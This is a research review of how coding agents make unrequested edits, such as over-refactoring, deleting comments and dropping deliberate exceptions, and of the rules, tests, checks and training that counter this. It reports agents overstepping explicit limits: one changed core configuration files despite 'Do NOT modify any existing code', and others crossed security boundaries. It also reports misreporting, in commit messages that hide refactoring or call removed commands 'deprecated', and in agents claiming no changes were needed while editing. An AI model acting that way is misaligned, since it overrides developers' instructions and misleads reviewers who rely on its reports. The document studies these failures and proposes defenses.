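One study measured how common unrequested restructuring is in 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 issues in Java projects. The issues described bugs and features, and none was mainly a request for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The agents ran in three harnesses with 12 models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

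In this sample, agents refactored less than human developers did on the same issues. A detection program found refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human patches, with an average of 0.66 refactorings per agent patch and 1.75 per human patch. In 10.65% of cases, only the agent refactored. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human patches all resolved their issues and many of the agents' patches didn't, and there is less occasion to refactor in a patch that falls short of a solution.

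Unrequested edits can still be necessary. When the researchers used two models to classify the agents' refactorings, DeepSeek V3.2 classified 46% as unnecessary for resolving the issue and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%.

Patches with refactoring were less likely to compile, with an odds ratio of 0.42 after adjusting for the issue's difficulty, the model, the harness and the size of the patch. If half of otherwise similar patches compiled without refactoring, about 30% would compile with it. Refactoring was not significantly associated with whether the patch resolved the issue (odds ratio 1.09). Results also differed by the kind of refactoring. Patches that restructured whole methods did worse on both outcomes, and those that removed elements such as unneeded parameters did better.

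Refactoring may have caused some of the compilation failures, but an agent that misunderstood the issue could also be more likely both to restructure code and to break it. Patches compiled more often after a model filtered out or repaired doubtful refactorings. This supports a causal effect, though the model could have corrected other errors at the same time.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a task that makes unrequested changes easier to spot. The researchers told agents to move a function to another file and update the files that depended on it, then compared the moved function with the original. Agents in two harnesses altered the function's code or description in 10.5% to 38.0% of cases, depending on the model. These rates also count tasks that only delete files, so the rate for moves alone may be higher. Some changes could be legitimate, since a moved function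 may need to refer to other code differently.

### Ten requests in a row to refactor

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested whether agents stop when there is little left to improve. Their 60 Java programs were 50 short solutions to standard problems and ten highly graded student projects. Five models, running in Claude Code or Codex CLI, worked on each program for ten turns while a simulated developer kept asking for more refactoring without saying what to change or why.

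The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first made no edits on about the third turn, on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until about the tenth. By the time a model first stopped, it had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. Measures of code quality improved sharply with the first turn but very little afterward, so the first round of edits may have been worthwhile.

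An agent that stopped editing could start again. On the short programs, Opus 4.8 changed 6.69 times as many lines after its first pause as the programs had originally contained. Some agents also edited the code in the same turn in which they said it needed no more changes. On the student projects, Opus did so in 71.7% of the turns in which it said this.

That last figure is uncertain because the researchers identified these statements with a list of phrases. The list matched 430 of the turns without an edit and, by their accuracy figures, about 167 turns with one. Some of those 167 replies may have said "no further changes are needed" after the agent had finished its edits, which wouldn't contradict the edits.

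The experiment is also weak evidence of over-editing in everyday use, because the simulated developer asked for every round of refactoring. Jiang and colleagues describe this developer as a worst case and interpret the results as over-compliance, meaning that the agent gives in to a request it has reason to refuse. They didn't check whether the programs still worked after the refactoring.

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, found more settled behavior in GPT-5.1. They had it improve the readability of 230 Java snippets five times in a row. It made large changes at first, renaming things, splitting up methods and deleting comments, and then changed less and less. The same happened when the snippets started with meaningless names or no comments. They conclude that the model may have an internal representation of what readable code looks like.

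The results of the two experiments aren't entirely consistent. A model with a fixed idea of good code shouldn't keep reversing its own improvements, but in the short programs Jiang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 of its own earlier additions per program. Their agents worked on larger programs with a user who kept pushing, which may explain why they took longer to settle.

### Good code in general, or code like its neighbors

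Regularization would move code toward the dominant pattern around it. Most of the edits in these experiments don't look like that. Zhu, Lim and Kan had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 working repairs with the highest excess from five models, and a repair could belong to several categories:

| Kind of change | Share of repairs |
| --- | --- |
| Added checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Rewrote how the function processes its data | 63.2% |
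| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% |

GPT-5.5 had written many of these repairs itself. Without them, added checks fell to 53.0%, but the top two categories were still well ahead.

The functions in that benchmark, like the Java snippets and the C++ programs, had no surrounding repository. The models had no neighboring code to conform to, so their edits must have come from their training or from the request. These experiments show that models over-edit without a dominant pattern, but not whether one would make them edit more or differently.

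The agents in the other experiments did have surrounding code, but nobody recorded whether their edits made the edited code more like the code around it. A refactoring detector detects changes such as renaming a variable or splitting a method, so it wouldn't count a new retry setting. A count of changed lines would include the payment line, but only as one of thousands.

Small edits can still change what a program does. Among repairs with an excess above 0 but no higher than 0.1, 17.9% changed the function's outputs or side effects, 13.8% added checks, and 2.4% rewrote the data processing. An extra retry on a card charge, for example, would count as a change to outputs or side effects. However, when five models labeled a sample of repairs, they agreed only moderately on which ones made such changes.

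The shop example can't separate the two explanations either, because retrying is both what most of its calls do and a common way to make software more robust. Reversing the pattern would help:

| Program | If agents make code like its neighbors | If agents make code more robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven calls retry, the payment call doesn't | Add retries to the payment call | Add retries to the payment call |
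| Eleven calls don't retry, the tax lookup does | Remove retries from the tax lookup | Keep them there, and perhaps add them to other calls |

Suppose the developer asks for better logging in the second program and the agent removes the tax lookup's retries. A general preference for robust code can't explain that edit. If the agent instead adds retries everywhere, it isn't following the majority. Agents may sometimes remove retries and sometimes add them, and an agent that knows retries can cause double charges may leave the payment call alone in the first program.

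Experimenters have to plant the exceptions themselves, because in an ordinary repository an agent that changes an odd line may have fixed a mistake. They also need two versions of each exception, one with a comment giving the reason for it and one without. If agents change the exception only when it has no comment, they were probably treating it as an error. If they change it just as often with the comment, they either ignored the reason or overrode it.

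### No direct test of labeled exceptions

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this, or one that measures whether comments such as "intentional" or "do not change" protect the code below them. Zhu and colleagues scored only new code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used materials close to what such an experiment would need. It removed redundant comments and suppression markers, which make an automated checker ignore a particular line, and left the working code unchanged. But it measured how much text the agents had to process, not whether the marked lines survived.

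An agent can change existing code even when told not to. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a reported incident in which a developer told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code" and it changed core configuration files anyway, after which the system wouldn't start. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and an instruction in a request may work differently from a comment beside the code.

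Models sometimes delete or reword comments, so the comment itself might not survive. Peitek and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for more readable code and found that it deleted comments. They recommend safeguards for useful explanations. Do and colleagues asked agents to fill in functions that had a written description but no code. GPT-5 changed the description in 50.5% of tasks in one harness and 59.3% in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code did so in 2.2%. These figures don't show how often the meaning was lost, because any change in wording counted and some tasks had the agent return a whole function instead of editing the file.

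A protective comment can therefore fail in two stages. An agent tidying the checkout code might delete the warning about double charges but leave `retries=0` in place. The program would still work correctly, and no test would fail. The next agent to open the file would then find an unexplained exception among eleven calls that retry, and might make it retry too.

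## Records of agents at work in real repositories

Developers have used coding agents on thousands of public projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Each commit there records a set of changes and a short message. It doesn't show what the agent had read, and it seldom shows whether a changed line had been unusual on purpose.

### Checking instructions against agents' commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, drawn from 268 repositories, with the instruction files in force at the time. A small language model extracted 14,902 statements from the files and picked out 6,552 specific instructions that would leave a trace in the code if followed. "Run the linter" (a style checker) didn't qualify, because the committed code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

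For each instruction, another model wrote ten short programs to check compliance and ten pairs of made-up commits, each pair containing one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a program only if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another program. This produced checks for 4,123 instructions. For 2,053 of these, at least one agent commit had changed the relevant type of file, and the researchers ran the check on every such commit.

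On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

The split is partly due to small samples. Half of the instructions had three commits or fewer, and 540 had only one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. But chance can't explain all of it. If agents obeyed every instruction 60% of the time at random, an instruction with five commits would score 0% or 100% only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% had one of those scores. Something about the instruction, the project or the check must therefore produce the same result repeatedly.

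### Why the figure is lower than in experiments

In short trials, agents followed priority rules almost perfectly. Faulty checks could explain much of the gap. One of the researchers read 94 accepted programs and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested the instruction as written. The most common mistake was treating an example as the rule. If an instruction file recommended descriptive test names "such as `test_refund`", a faulty program might require that exact name and fail nearly every commit.

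If all the faulty programs behaved like that, they could account for about 29 of the 37 percentage points in the never-followed group. This is a worst case, because other checks were too lenient. Most of the programs counted a commit as compliant when it contained nothing relevant, and the researchers screened out irrelevant commits only by file type. They can't tell which kind of error had the larger effect. Someone could find out by reading the programs for the 766 instructions that agents supposedly never followed.

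Old code can also count against an agent, because the checks look at the whole file after the commit. Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md says that all service calls retry three times, and an agent fixes a typo in the payment file without touching `retries=0`. A check for that rule would record a violation. The agent would have passed if it had changed the line to `retries=3`, so a higher compliance score can mean that an agent has broken more deliberate exceptions.

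Voria and colleagues have each file as it was before the commit, so they could test this explanation too. They could run the same checks on the earlier version and count only new violations, but they don't report doing so.

Agents may also really follow instructions less often in everyday work. The files contained 24 statements on average, while the trials of priority rules tested one rule at a time. If the number of statements is the problem, agents should do better with short files, which the researchers could check. They could also compare wordings, since other researchers found that rephrasing a single rule made a large difference. They can't tell from commits how long a session had lasted, whether the harness had dropped an instruction from the model's context, or whether a person had edited the code before committing it.

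Whether agents follow an instruction also seems to depend on its kind. They followed instructions about implementation, such as coding conventions, 63.6% of the time on average, and those about testing 49.2% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Copilot's rate was 66.0% and Claude Code's was 52.2%, but their instruction files contained different instructions, so Copilot isn't necessarily better at following them.

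A high score also doesn't show that the instruction had any effect. An agent that already writes Python names in the usual style will comply with a rule requiring that style even if it never reads the rule. The researchers acknowledge that they never observed the same work without the instruction. For these reasons, 59.8% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would respect a rule protecting the payment call.

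### Refactoring that the commit message doesn't mention

Reviewers often use a commit's message to decide what to look for in the commit. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 14,998 agent commits that changed Java code, 89% of them by Codex. A detection program found 51,412 refactorings, of which 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits whose messages did not indicate refactoring.

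The true share of unannounced refactoring is probably higher. The researchers searched the messages for 87 words and phrases that earlier work had associated with refactoring, including "add", "fix" and "change". A message such as "Fix login error" would count as announcing any refactoring in the same commit.

The published counts also show that unannounced refactoring wasn't always minor. Of the 5,789 commits that contained refactoring, 3,907 announced it. The other 1,882 averaged about ten refactorings each, compared with about eight in the announced group, though a few very large commits could have raised either average. Horikawa and colleagues describe unannounced refactoring as sporadic, but they compare the announced group with all other commits, including more than 9,000 that contained no refactoring.

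So a request for better logging in the shop could produce a commit that has a message about logging but also renames ten variables, reorganizes functions, and changes one retry setting. A reviewer who expects only logging changes may skim the rest. The study can't show whether this happened, since refactoring detectors don't detect changed settings. Developers may also have described the refactoring elsewhere, such as in the discussion of the proposed change.

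Some of the refactoring made code more uniform. In one example, an agent renamed methods in several files to make them consistent. Variable renames made up 7.6% of the refactorings in the announced group, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of human developers. But the data don't show whether the new names matched the surrounding code or whether any of the old names had differed for a reason.

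### Naming styles on GitHub

If agents keep moving code toward the most common form, names across GitHub might become more alike. Programmers usually join the words in a name with underscores (snake_case, as in `retry_count`) or with capital letters (camelCase, as in `retryCount`).

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked naming in 22,074 repositories linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The language models the researchers tested also used snake_case more than human programmers did. But the researchers note that some of the naming trends began before language models were widely used.

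That rise isn't enough to show regularization, because when one style grows from 41% to 50% of names, the split between it and all the others becomes more even. Whether variety has fallen has to be measured directly.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, did this for six programming languages. They described each repository by 27 features, such as the average length of its function names and the share in snake_case, and scaled each feature from 0 to 1. They then calculated the distance between every two repositories created in the same quarter:

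d = √(sum of the squared differences in the 27 features)

The average distance between Python repositories fell from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 19.7%. For scale, two repositories that differ by 0.2 on every feature are about 1.04 apart. The newest repositories in the other five languages were also less varied, but the trend over time differed between languages. TypeScript names, for example, had become more varied for years before the trend reversed.

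The researchers also compared repositories created in September 2025 by whether any commit message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Function names followed the language's dominant style more often in repositories with such a message. In Python, 80.2% of function names were in snake_case, compared with 73.2% in the other repositories. In Java, 85.6% were in camelCase, compared with 77.8%.

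This is consistent with language models reinforcing dominant patterns, but it doesn't show that they do. Developers who mention these tools may already prefer conventional names. A message can also mention ChatGPT because the program uses it, and many people use such tools without saying so.

The repositories that mention the tools also can't account for the whole decline. They made up 4.0% of new Python repositories in September 2025, so at that rate about 7.8% of pairs would include at least one of them. Even if the distance in all those pairs were zero, the average would fall by only about that much. The rest of the decline would have to come from unmentioned use of language models or from something else, such as a change in the kinds of projects people start.

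The timing also weakens the explanation based on coding agents. Variety began to fall in several languages around 2023–2024, before Claude Code and Codex CLI came out in 2025, so those two agents could not have contributed to the start of the decline. Earlier chatbots and autocomplete tools could have.

Language models could have caused the decline without erasing any exceptions, because Tamura and Tsugawa compared different repositories created at different times. Average variety could fall without anyone renaming anything, much as new regular verbs made English more regular while most old irregular verbs survived. Local habits also survived in five of the six languages, where developers who were close to each other in a network of past collaborations still had more similar naming styles than those further apart.

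New code may also carry more of a model's own habits than edited code does. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had six models solve Python problems. When the models wrote from scratch, their programs had similarity scores of 0.21 to 0.27 with human solutions. When they had a human solution to revise, the scores were 0.50 to 0.85. The models therefore kept much of the human code when revising, though an overall similarity score doesn't measure whether they kept the unusual parts.

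### What developers report

The best-documented loss of a deliberate exception is in Linux. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that at a conference in June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin presented a patch written entirely by a language model, including the message. The patch, *tracing* (Levin, 2025), replaced a custom-made hash table (a structure for finding data quickly) with the kernel's standard version. The old line that created the table ended in `event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly`, where `__read_mostly` is a performance hint that places data in a separate section of memory because the kernel reads it often but rarely changes it. The model's replacement, `DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS)`, leaves out the hint, although the standard code has a variant, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, that would have kept it. The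 patch's message explains the conversion but doesn't mention the loss. The model's exact instructions aren't public, so it is unclear whether they mentioned preserving such details.

The patch added seven lines and deleted twelve. Levin, who had written the kernel's standard hash table code, reviewed the patch and missed that it removed a hint. The maintainer who accepted it, nevets (2025), missed this too, and explained in *ReviewGPT* that Levin wouldn't have removed the hint lightly without mentioning it. That trust was misplaced because Levin hadn't written the patch. Two experts overlooked a deleted line in a short patch, and an exception missing from new code is harder to catch than a deleted line.

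The consequences were probably small. nevets noted the table is used only for trace output, where speed isn't critical, and another developer commenting on Corbet's article thought removing the hint might even be an improvement. The purpose of the patch was to move to the standard version, so the case shows an exception getting lost during a deliberate cleanup. It doesn't show that a model would have removed the hint during unrelated work.

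In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the coding assistant kept changing the AI models specified in their code back to older ones. The user had to check the code at the start of every session. They had chosen the newer models deliberately, so the most likely cause is a default from the assistant's training.

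Comments disappear in everyday use as well as in experiments. In *Unintended Code Alterations in Agent Mode*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its agent deleted comments or translated them into English without being asked. In the user's example, a Chinese comment becomes `// Validate input`. That translation is harmless to anyone who reads English, but a deleted comment may have explained a deliberate exception.

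Another Cursor user asked for new commands in a Makefile, a file of shortcuts for common tasks. According to *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, the agent replaced the whole file and removed working commands such as `make dev`. The deletion was easy to miss because the commit changed about 62 files. The commit message mentioned the removal but called the commands "deprecated", so a reviewer who trusted it would have thought the deletion was intentional. These were ordinary commands, but a deliberate exception could disappear in the same way.

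Some developers have the opposite complaint. The blog post *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, from Perhaps worth considering, argues that agents assume all existing code is there for a reason. They might, for example, preserve support for a feature the developer added yesterday and is now trying to replace. The title refers to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. An agent that behaves this way would probably leave `retries=0` alone, but it would also preserve a forgotten retry setting that was a mistake.

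We can't tell from these reports how often either problem occurs, because people complain when an agent breaks something but don't post when an odd line survives an edit. Commit histories do include the lines that survived. A researcher could search them for lines that developers had marked "intentional" or "do not change", then count how many remained after agents edited the same files. That count would miss unlabeled exceptions, such as the shop's payment line if it had no comment.

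## Ways to protect an exception and the evidence for each

The shop's developers can protect `retries=0` with text that the agent reads before it edits, or with a test, a check or a reviewer that examines the edit afterward. AI companies can also train their models to make smaller edits. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on an existing, labeled exception, so the evidence for each comes from similar situations.

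| Measure | Helps against overwriting | Helps against missing the exception in new code | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule with a scope and a priority | Probably | Yes, if the agent recognizes the case | Agents followed such rules when adding new code |
| Comment giving the reason | Probably | Only if the agent opens that file | Inferred, plus one case where it failed |
| Request to preserve existing code | Partly | No | Smaller repairs to short functions |
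| Test | Yes | Only in code the test runs | Inferred from what the test does |
| Automatic check | Yes | Yes, for calls it can detect | A few trials in one repository |
| Review of the changes | Sometimes | Rarely | Individual cases |
| Training for smaller edits | Partly | No | Small models repairing planted bugs |

### A rule that names the exception

A rule for the shop's AGENTS.md could read:

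```
Calls that charge a card never retry: use retries=0. This covers
checkout, renewals and any charge added later. It takes precedence over
existing code and over the rule that service calls retry three times.
Don't add retries to an existing charge, even to make calls consistent.
```

The rule mentions renewals because an agent might not recognize a renewal as a card charge. It includes a statement of priority because agents followed rules with such a statement in 59 of 60 runs, even though all the existing code contradicted those rules. Those agents were adding new code, so the instruction about existing charges is untested.

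Rules may work less well when an agent edits existing code. In McMillan's experiment with the marker comment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but in only 45.1% when it refactored an existing sidebar. The refactor was the only task that mainly changed existing code, so something else about it could explain the gap.

McMillan's experiment didn't show that agents follow a rule less often when the instruction file is longer. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500, and these differences could be due to chance. But the marker rule applied to every function the agent wrote. A payment rule might apply to one task in fifty and be easier to overlook. Anthropic advises keeping files under 200 lines because, it says, longer files reduce adherence. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos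 Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) cites this advice and, using 200 lines as its threshold, found overloaded instruction files in 42 of 100 popular projects.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

The payment rule is mostly a prohibition, and some evidence suggests that prohibitions are the more useful kind of rule. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an instruction file with 18 rules and had it work on 35 real bug reports from GitHub. It solved 65.7% of them. The researchers then removed one rule at a time and repeated the tasks.

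Removing "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" lowered the success rate by 20 points. Removing the rule against new dependencies lowered it by 8.6 points, and removing the rule against changing unrelated files lowered it by 5.7. Removing any one of four positive instructions (read the test files, follow the existing code style, handle edge cases, preserve backward compatibility) raised it by more than five points. The other eleven rules made little difference.

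Those three drops amount to seven, three and two of the 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, and it disappears if only changes above ten points count. Their other experiments fit it poorly. In one, the agent succeeded 60.3% of the time with files of ten safety rules, which they define as prohibitions, and 63.8% of the time with files of ten rules about tools and process. In another, which tested one rule at a time, the rule against new dependencies was among the worst. With that rule, the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it usually solved, although about two failures would be normal without any rule.

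The experiment measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it obeyed the rule. Tsuchida and colleagues measured obedience and found it was lowest when a rule began with "Never". Their rule required the agent to add something, which is awkward to phrase as a prohibition. For the shop, "never retry" and "use retries=0" describe the same choice, so the rule can include both.

The rule against unrelated refactoring could still help exceptions survive, because an agent that edits fewer lines has fewer chances to overwrite one. It wouldn't help with the renewal call, where writing the new line is part of the task.

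### Instruction files and task success

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an instruction file helps at all. On 58 tasks, the agent solved 50.0% without a file and between 56.9% and 63.8% with one, depending on which of seven kinds of file it had. Rules taken at random from other projects did as well as carefully chosen ones. The researchers suggest that any instructions make the agent more careful.

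That explanation may not be needed. They had picked tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, so results varied from run to run. In their next experiment, the agent solved an average of 60.3% of the same 58 tasks over three runs without a file. This is in the middle of the range for the seven files, so the files may not have helped.

Other researchers also found little or no benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and harness. Instruction files written by developers raised success by 2.4% on average, and those written by a model lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another. None of these changes was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex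 288 times and found no measurable effect on correctness, though the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The agents mostly failed because they implemented features badly, which a file of facts about the project couldn't fix.

The payment rule is still worth including. The benchmarks test whether the requested change works, and a renewal call with three retries works until a reply gets lost. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents generally followed the instruction files. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They recommend using instruction files for requirements that the repository doesn't already document, such as non-standard practices, and the payment exception is one of these.

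### A comment that gives the reason

A comment is in front of the agent whenever it reads the line, even if the harness has dropped an earlier instruction from the prompt. For the shop it could be:

```
# Never retry a card charge. If the reply gets lost, the customer may
# already have paid, and a retry would charge them again.
# Remove this exception once every charge sends an idempotency key
# and the payment company permits retries.
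payments.charge(order, retries=0)
```

The comment refers to card charges in general, so an agent writing the renewal call can tell that the same reason applies to it. The comment also describes when the exception should end.

Such a comment wasn't enough in at least one case, described by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*. The encoder in Tiktoken, a library that converts text into the tokens a language model reads, can't accept certain malformed characters, so the existing code repairs the text and tries again. A comment next to this exception explains the reason for it. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the repair in the old code, as the task required, but left it out of the new code, and all 18 tests still passed.

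### Extracting rules from a repository

He and colleagues built a system called RepoNorm to prevent such omissions. It searches a repository for norms, which are the project's requirements and conventions, and writes them up for agents to consult. It records each norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the required behavior, s is the set of files it covers, c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. Some norms come from documentation. RepoNorm infers others from code by proposing a pattern, listing the code the pattern should cover, and looking for counterexamples.

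The researchers illustrate this with Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. Several of its functions take a list and return one value, and some of them return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. A model might propose this as the norm for all of them, but `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the norm to functions that pick an item from the list, such as `first` and `max`, and checks it again.

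This method is designed to keep exceptions to the dominant pattern. In the shop, it might start with the norm "service calls retry three times", find the payment call, and narrow the norm to calls that don't charge a card. It could still lose the exception in two ways.

RepoNorm sometimes inspects only a sample of the matching code. If the shop had 120 calls and RepoNorm inspected 30 at random, there would be a 25% chance that the sample included the payment call. But RepoNorm divides the code into groups before choosing a sample, so the real chance depends on the grouping.

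An agent also wouldn't learn from the narrower norm that card charges must never be retried, only that the retry rule doesn't cover them. A single line is weak evidence for a ban on retries, so RepoNorm would probably need the comment to infer one.

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm with three models on 121 tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent followed an average of 72.6% of applicable norms, up from 65.6%. Most of the gain came from norms about contributions, such as updating the changelog, where compliance rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Compliance with norms about how the program behaves, which would include the payment rule, didn't change detectably for any of the three models, which already followed 88% to 96% of those norms without help.

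It would matter for the shop if RepoNorm recorded a norm incorrectly or missed it. The researchers sampled 300 extracted norms and found that 86% were correct in every field, including the exception. But RepoNorm fully captured only 35 of the 160 norms they had identified as relevant to the tasks. A less strict version captured 84, with precision of 75%. The researchers don't report separately how often RepoNorm recorded an exception correctly. They could measure this by checking what RepoNorm wrote for each reference norm that has an exception.

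RepoNorm took about nine minutes to process each version of a repository. Agents that used its output needed 34% more tokens and 25% more time overall. The output also becomes outdated as the code changes, and a norm inferred from code can preserve a mistake repeated throughout the program.

### A test and an automatic check

A test can detect the double charge itself, whatever caused it:

```
@pytest.mark.parametrize("pay", [checkout, renew_subscription])
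def test_lost_reply_charges_once(pay):
    provider = FakeProvider(lose_every_reply=True)
    with pytest.raises(ReplyLost):
        pay(sample_order(), provider)
    assert provider.charges_made == 1
```

The fake payment company accepts each charge and then loses the reply. With `retries=0` it records one charge, and with `retries=3` it records four, so the test fails. A fake company that refused the connection would record no charges in either case and wouldn't reveal the problem.

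The test covers only the functions in its list. If an agent later adds a function for paying deposits, somebody has to add it to the list. An agent with permission to edit tests could also change the expected number to 4, so the team should protect the test file or have a person review any change to it.

An automatic check can cover calls that nobody has written yet. Before every commit, the shop could run a script that rejects any call in the `payments` module whose `retries` setting isn't 0, with a message pointing to the comment. The script could also check that the comment is still there, since agents sometimes delete comments.

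The evidence for such checks is encouraging but thin. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied a personal repository of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited every day. One recurring mistake was adding a skill without updating the skill count elsewhere in the documentation. In a replay with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the mistake occurred in all three runs without a check. With the check, the repository rejected the commit and listed the incorrect lines, and the agent corrected them in both completed runs. Five runs are too few for a statistically significant result.

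A written rule did worse in the same study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs with a rule about estimates and in two of three without one. The two mistakes are too different for a fair comparison, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger benchmark in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

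*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file at security boundaries and concluded that the file was only advice and that its effect depended on the agent. When a gate enforced the boundary, agents tried to cross it in 5 of 90 steps and were blocked every time. A script error also left the gate on in many runs that were meant to exclude it, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would have crossed the boundary with only the file.

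Checks also make mistakes. A guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. It also missed the dangerous command `git reset --hard` when other options came before `reset`. The shop's script would similarly reject `payments.status(order, retries=3)`, which only looks up whether a payment went through, and miss a charge made through `billing.renew`.

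### Limiting and reviewing the edit

Adding a request to keep the original code cut unnecessary editing by about a third in Zhu, Lim and Kan's experiment. The request is only one sentence long and makes the remaining changes easier to review, but it doesn't specify which code is the exception.

A team can also filter the edit after the agent makes it. Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, a tool that finds the refactorings in an agent's patch, has a model judge whether each is necessary and safe, and removes or repairs the doubtful ones. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% of the patches that had previously failed to resolve their issue now resolved it.

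RefUntangle wouldn't protect the payment line, because changing a setting isn't a refactoring. A similar tool could use a model to check every changed line against the developer's request. If the request was for better logging, the tool would flag a new retry setting as unrelated. But if the request was to make the calls more reliable, the model could make the same mistake as the agent.

A human reviewer can catch what the tools miss, especially when the agent has obviously done too much. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that added a lot of defensive code when the issue called for a longer timeout in an unreliable test. The reviewer told it to limit the changes to the "absolute minimum". A single changed digit is harder to notice, and two Linux experts overlooked a deleted performance hint even in a short patch.

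Many developers don't look that closely. *ZORO* (2026), which presents a system for making agents follow rules, describes approving an agent's suggestions and putting off verification as the easiest course. In its user study, the system led developers to spend less effort repeatedly checking code and more auditing the rules.

Review is weakest against a missed exception, because the reviewer has to know the payment rule already to notice the problem.

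### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu, Lim and Kan also tested whether training can make a model edit less. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 broken programs in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the minimal repairs. A variant of this method instead used the model's own working repairs with the smallest edits. Preference training (DPO) trained it to prefer its smallest working repair over its largest. In reinforcement learning, the model generated many repairs and received a score for each.

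They then tested each version on the kinds of bugs it was trained on and on 20 new kinds. They also gave each version a general coding test, on which the untrained model had scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | New kinds of bugs fixed | Excess editing on new kinds | General coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
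| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model overfitted. It learned to undo particular bugs but not to make small repairs in general. Its low figure for excess editing covers only the repairs that worked, which were fewer than half. The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed about as many new kinds of bugs as those trained with the other two methods, made smaller edits than either, and kept its general coding ability. On real Java bugs, reinforcement learning reduced the model's excess editing from 0.114 to 0.060, although the model fixed only about 7% of the bugs both before and after training.

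The score in reinforcement learning was

0.1 − excess editing, if the repair passes the tests

and −0.2 if it fails. In the 40-token checkout function from earlier, a repair that fixes only the broken operator scores 0.1. One that also changes `retries=0` to `retries=3` scores 0.075, so the model has little reason to avoid it. Adding a harmless 20-token input check scores −0.225, which is worse than not fixing the bug.

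A test for double charges would make a large difference here, because the repair that adds retries would then fail and score −0.2. A company that wanted models to respect exceptions could put some in the training programs, along with tests that fail if the exceptions are removed. Zhu, Lim and Kan didn't try this.

### When the protection outlives its reason

Suppose the shop starts sending idempotency keys and its payment company permits retries. The developers now want card charges to retry, but the rule in AGENTS.md forbids it and the check rejects it. The test may also fail if its simulated payment company doesn't recognize repeated charges. These obstacles at least force someone to decide whether to keep the exception, but the team has to find and update every safeguard. If the team forgets to update AGENTS.md, agents may keep following the old rule.

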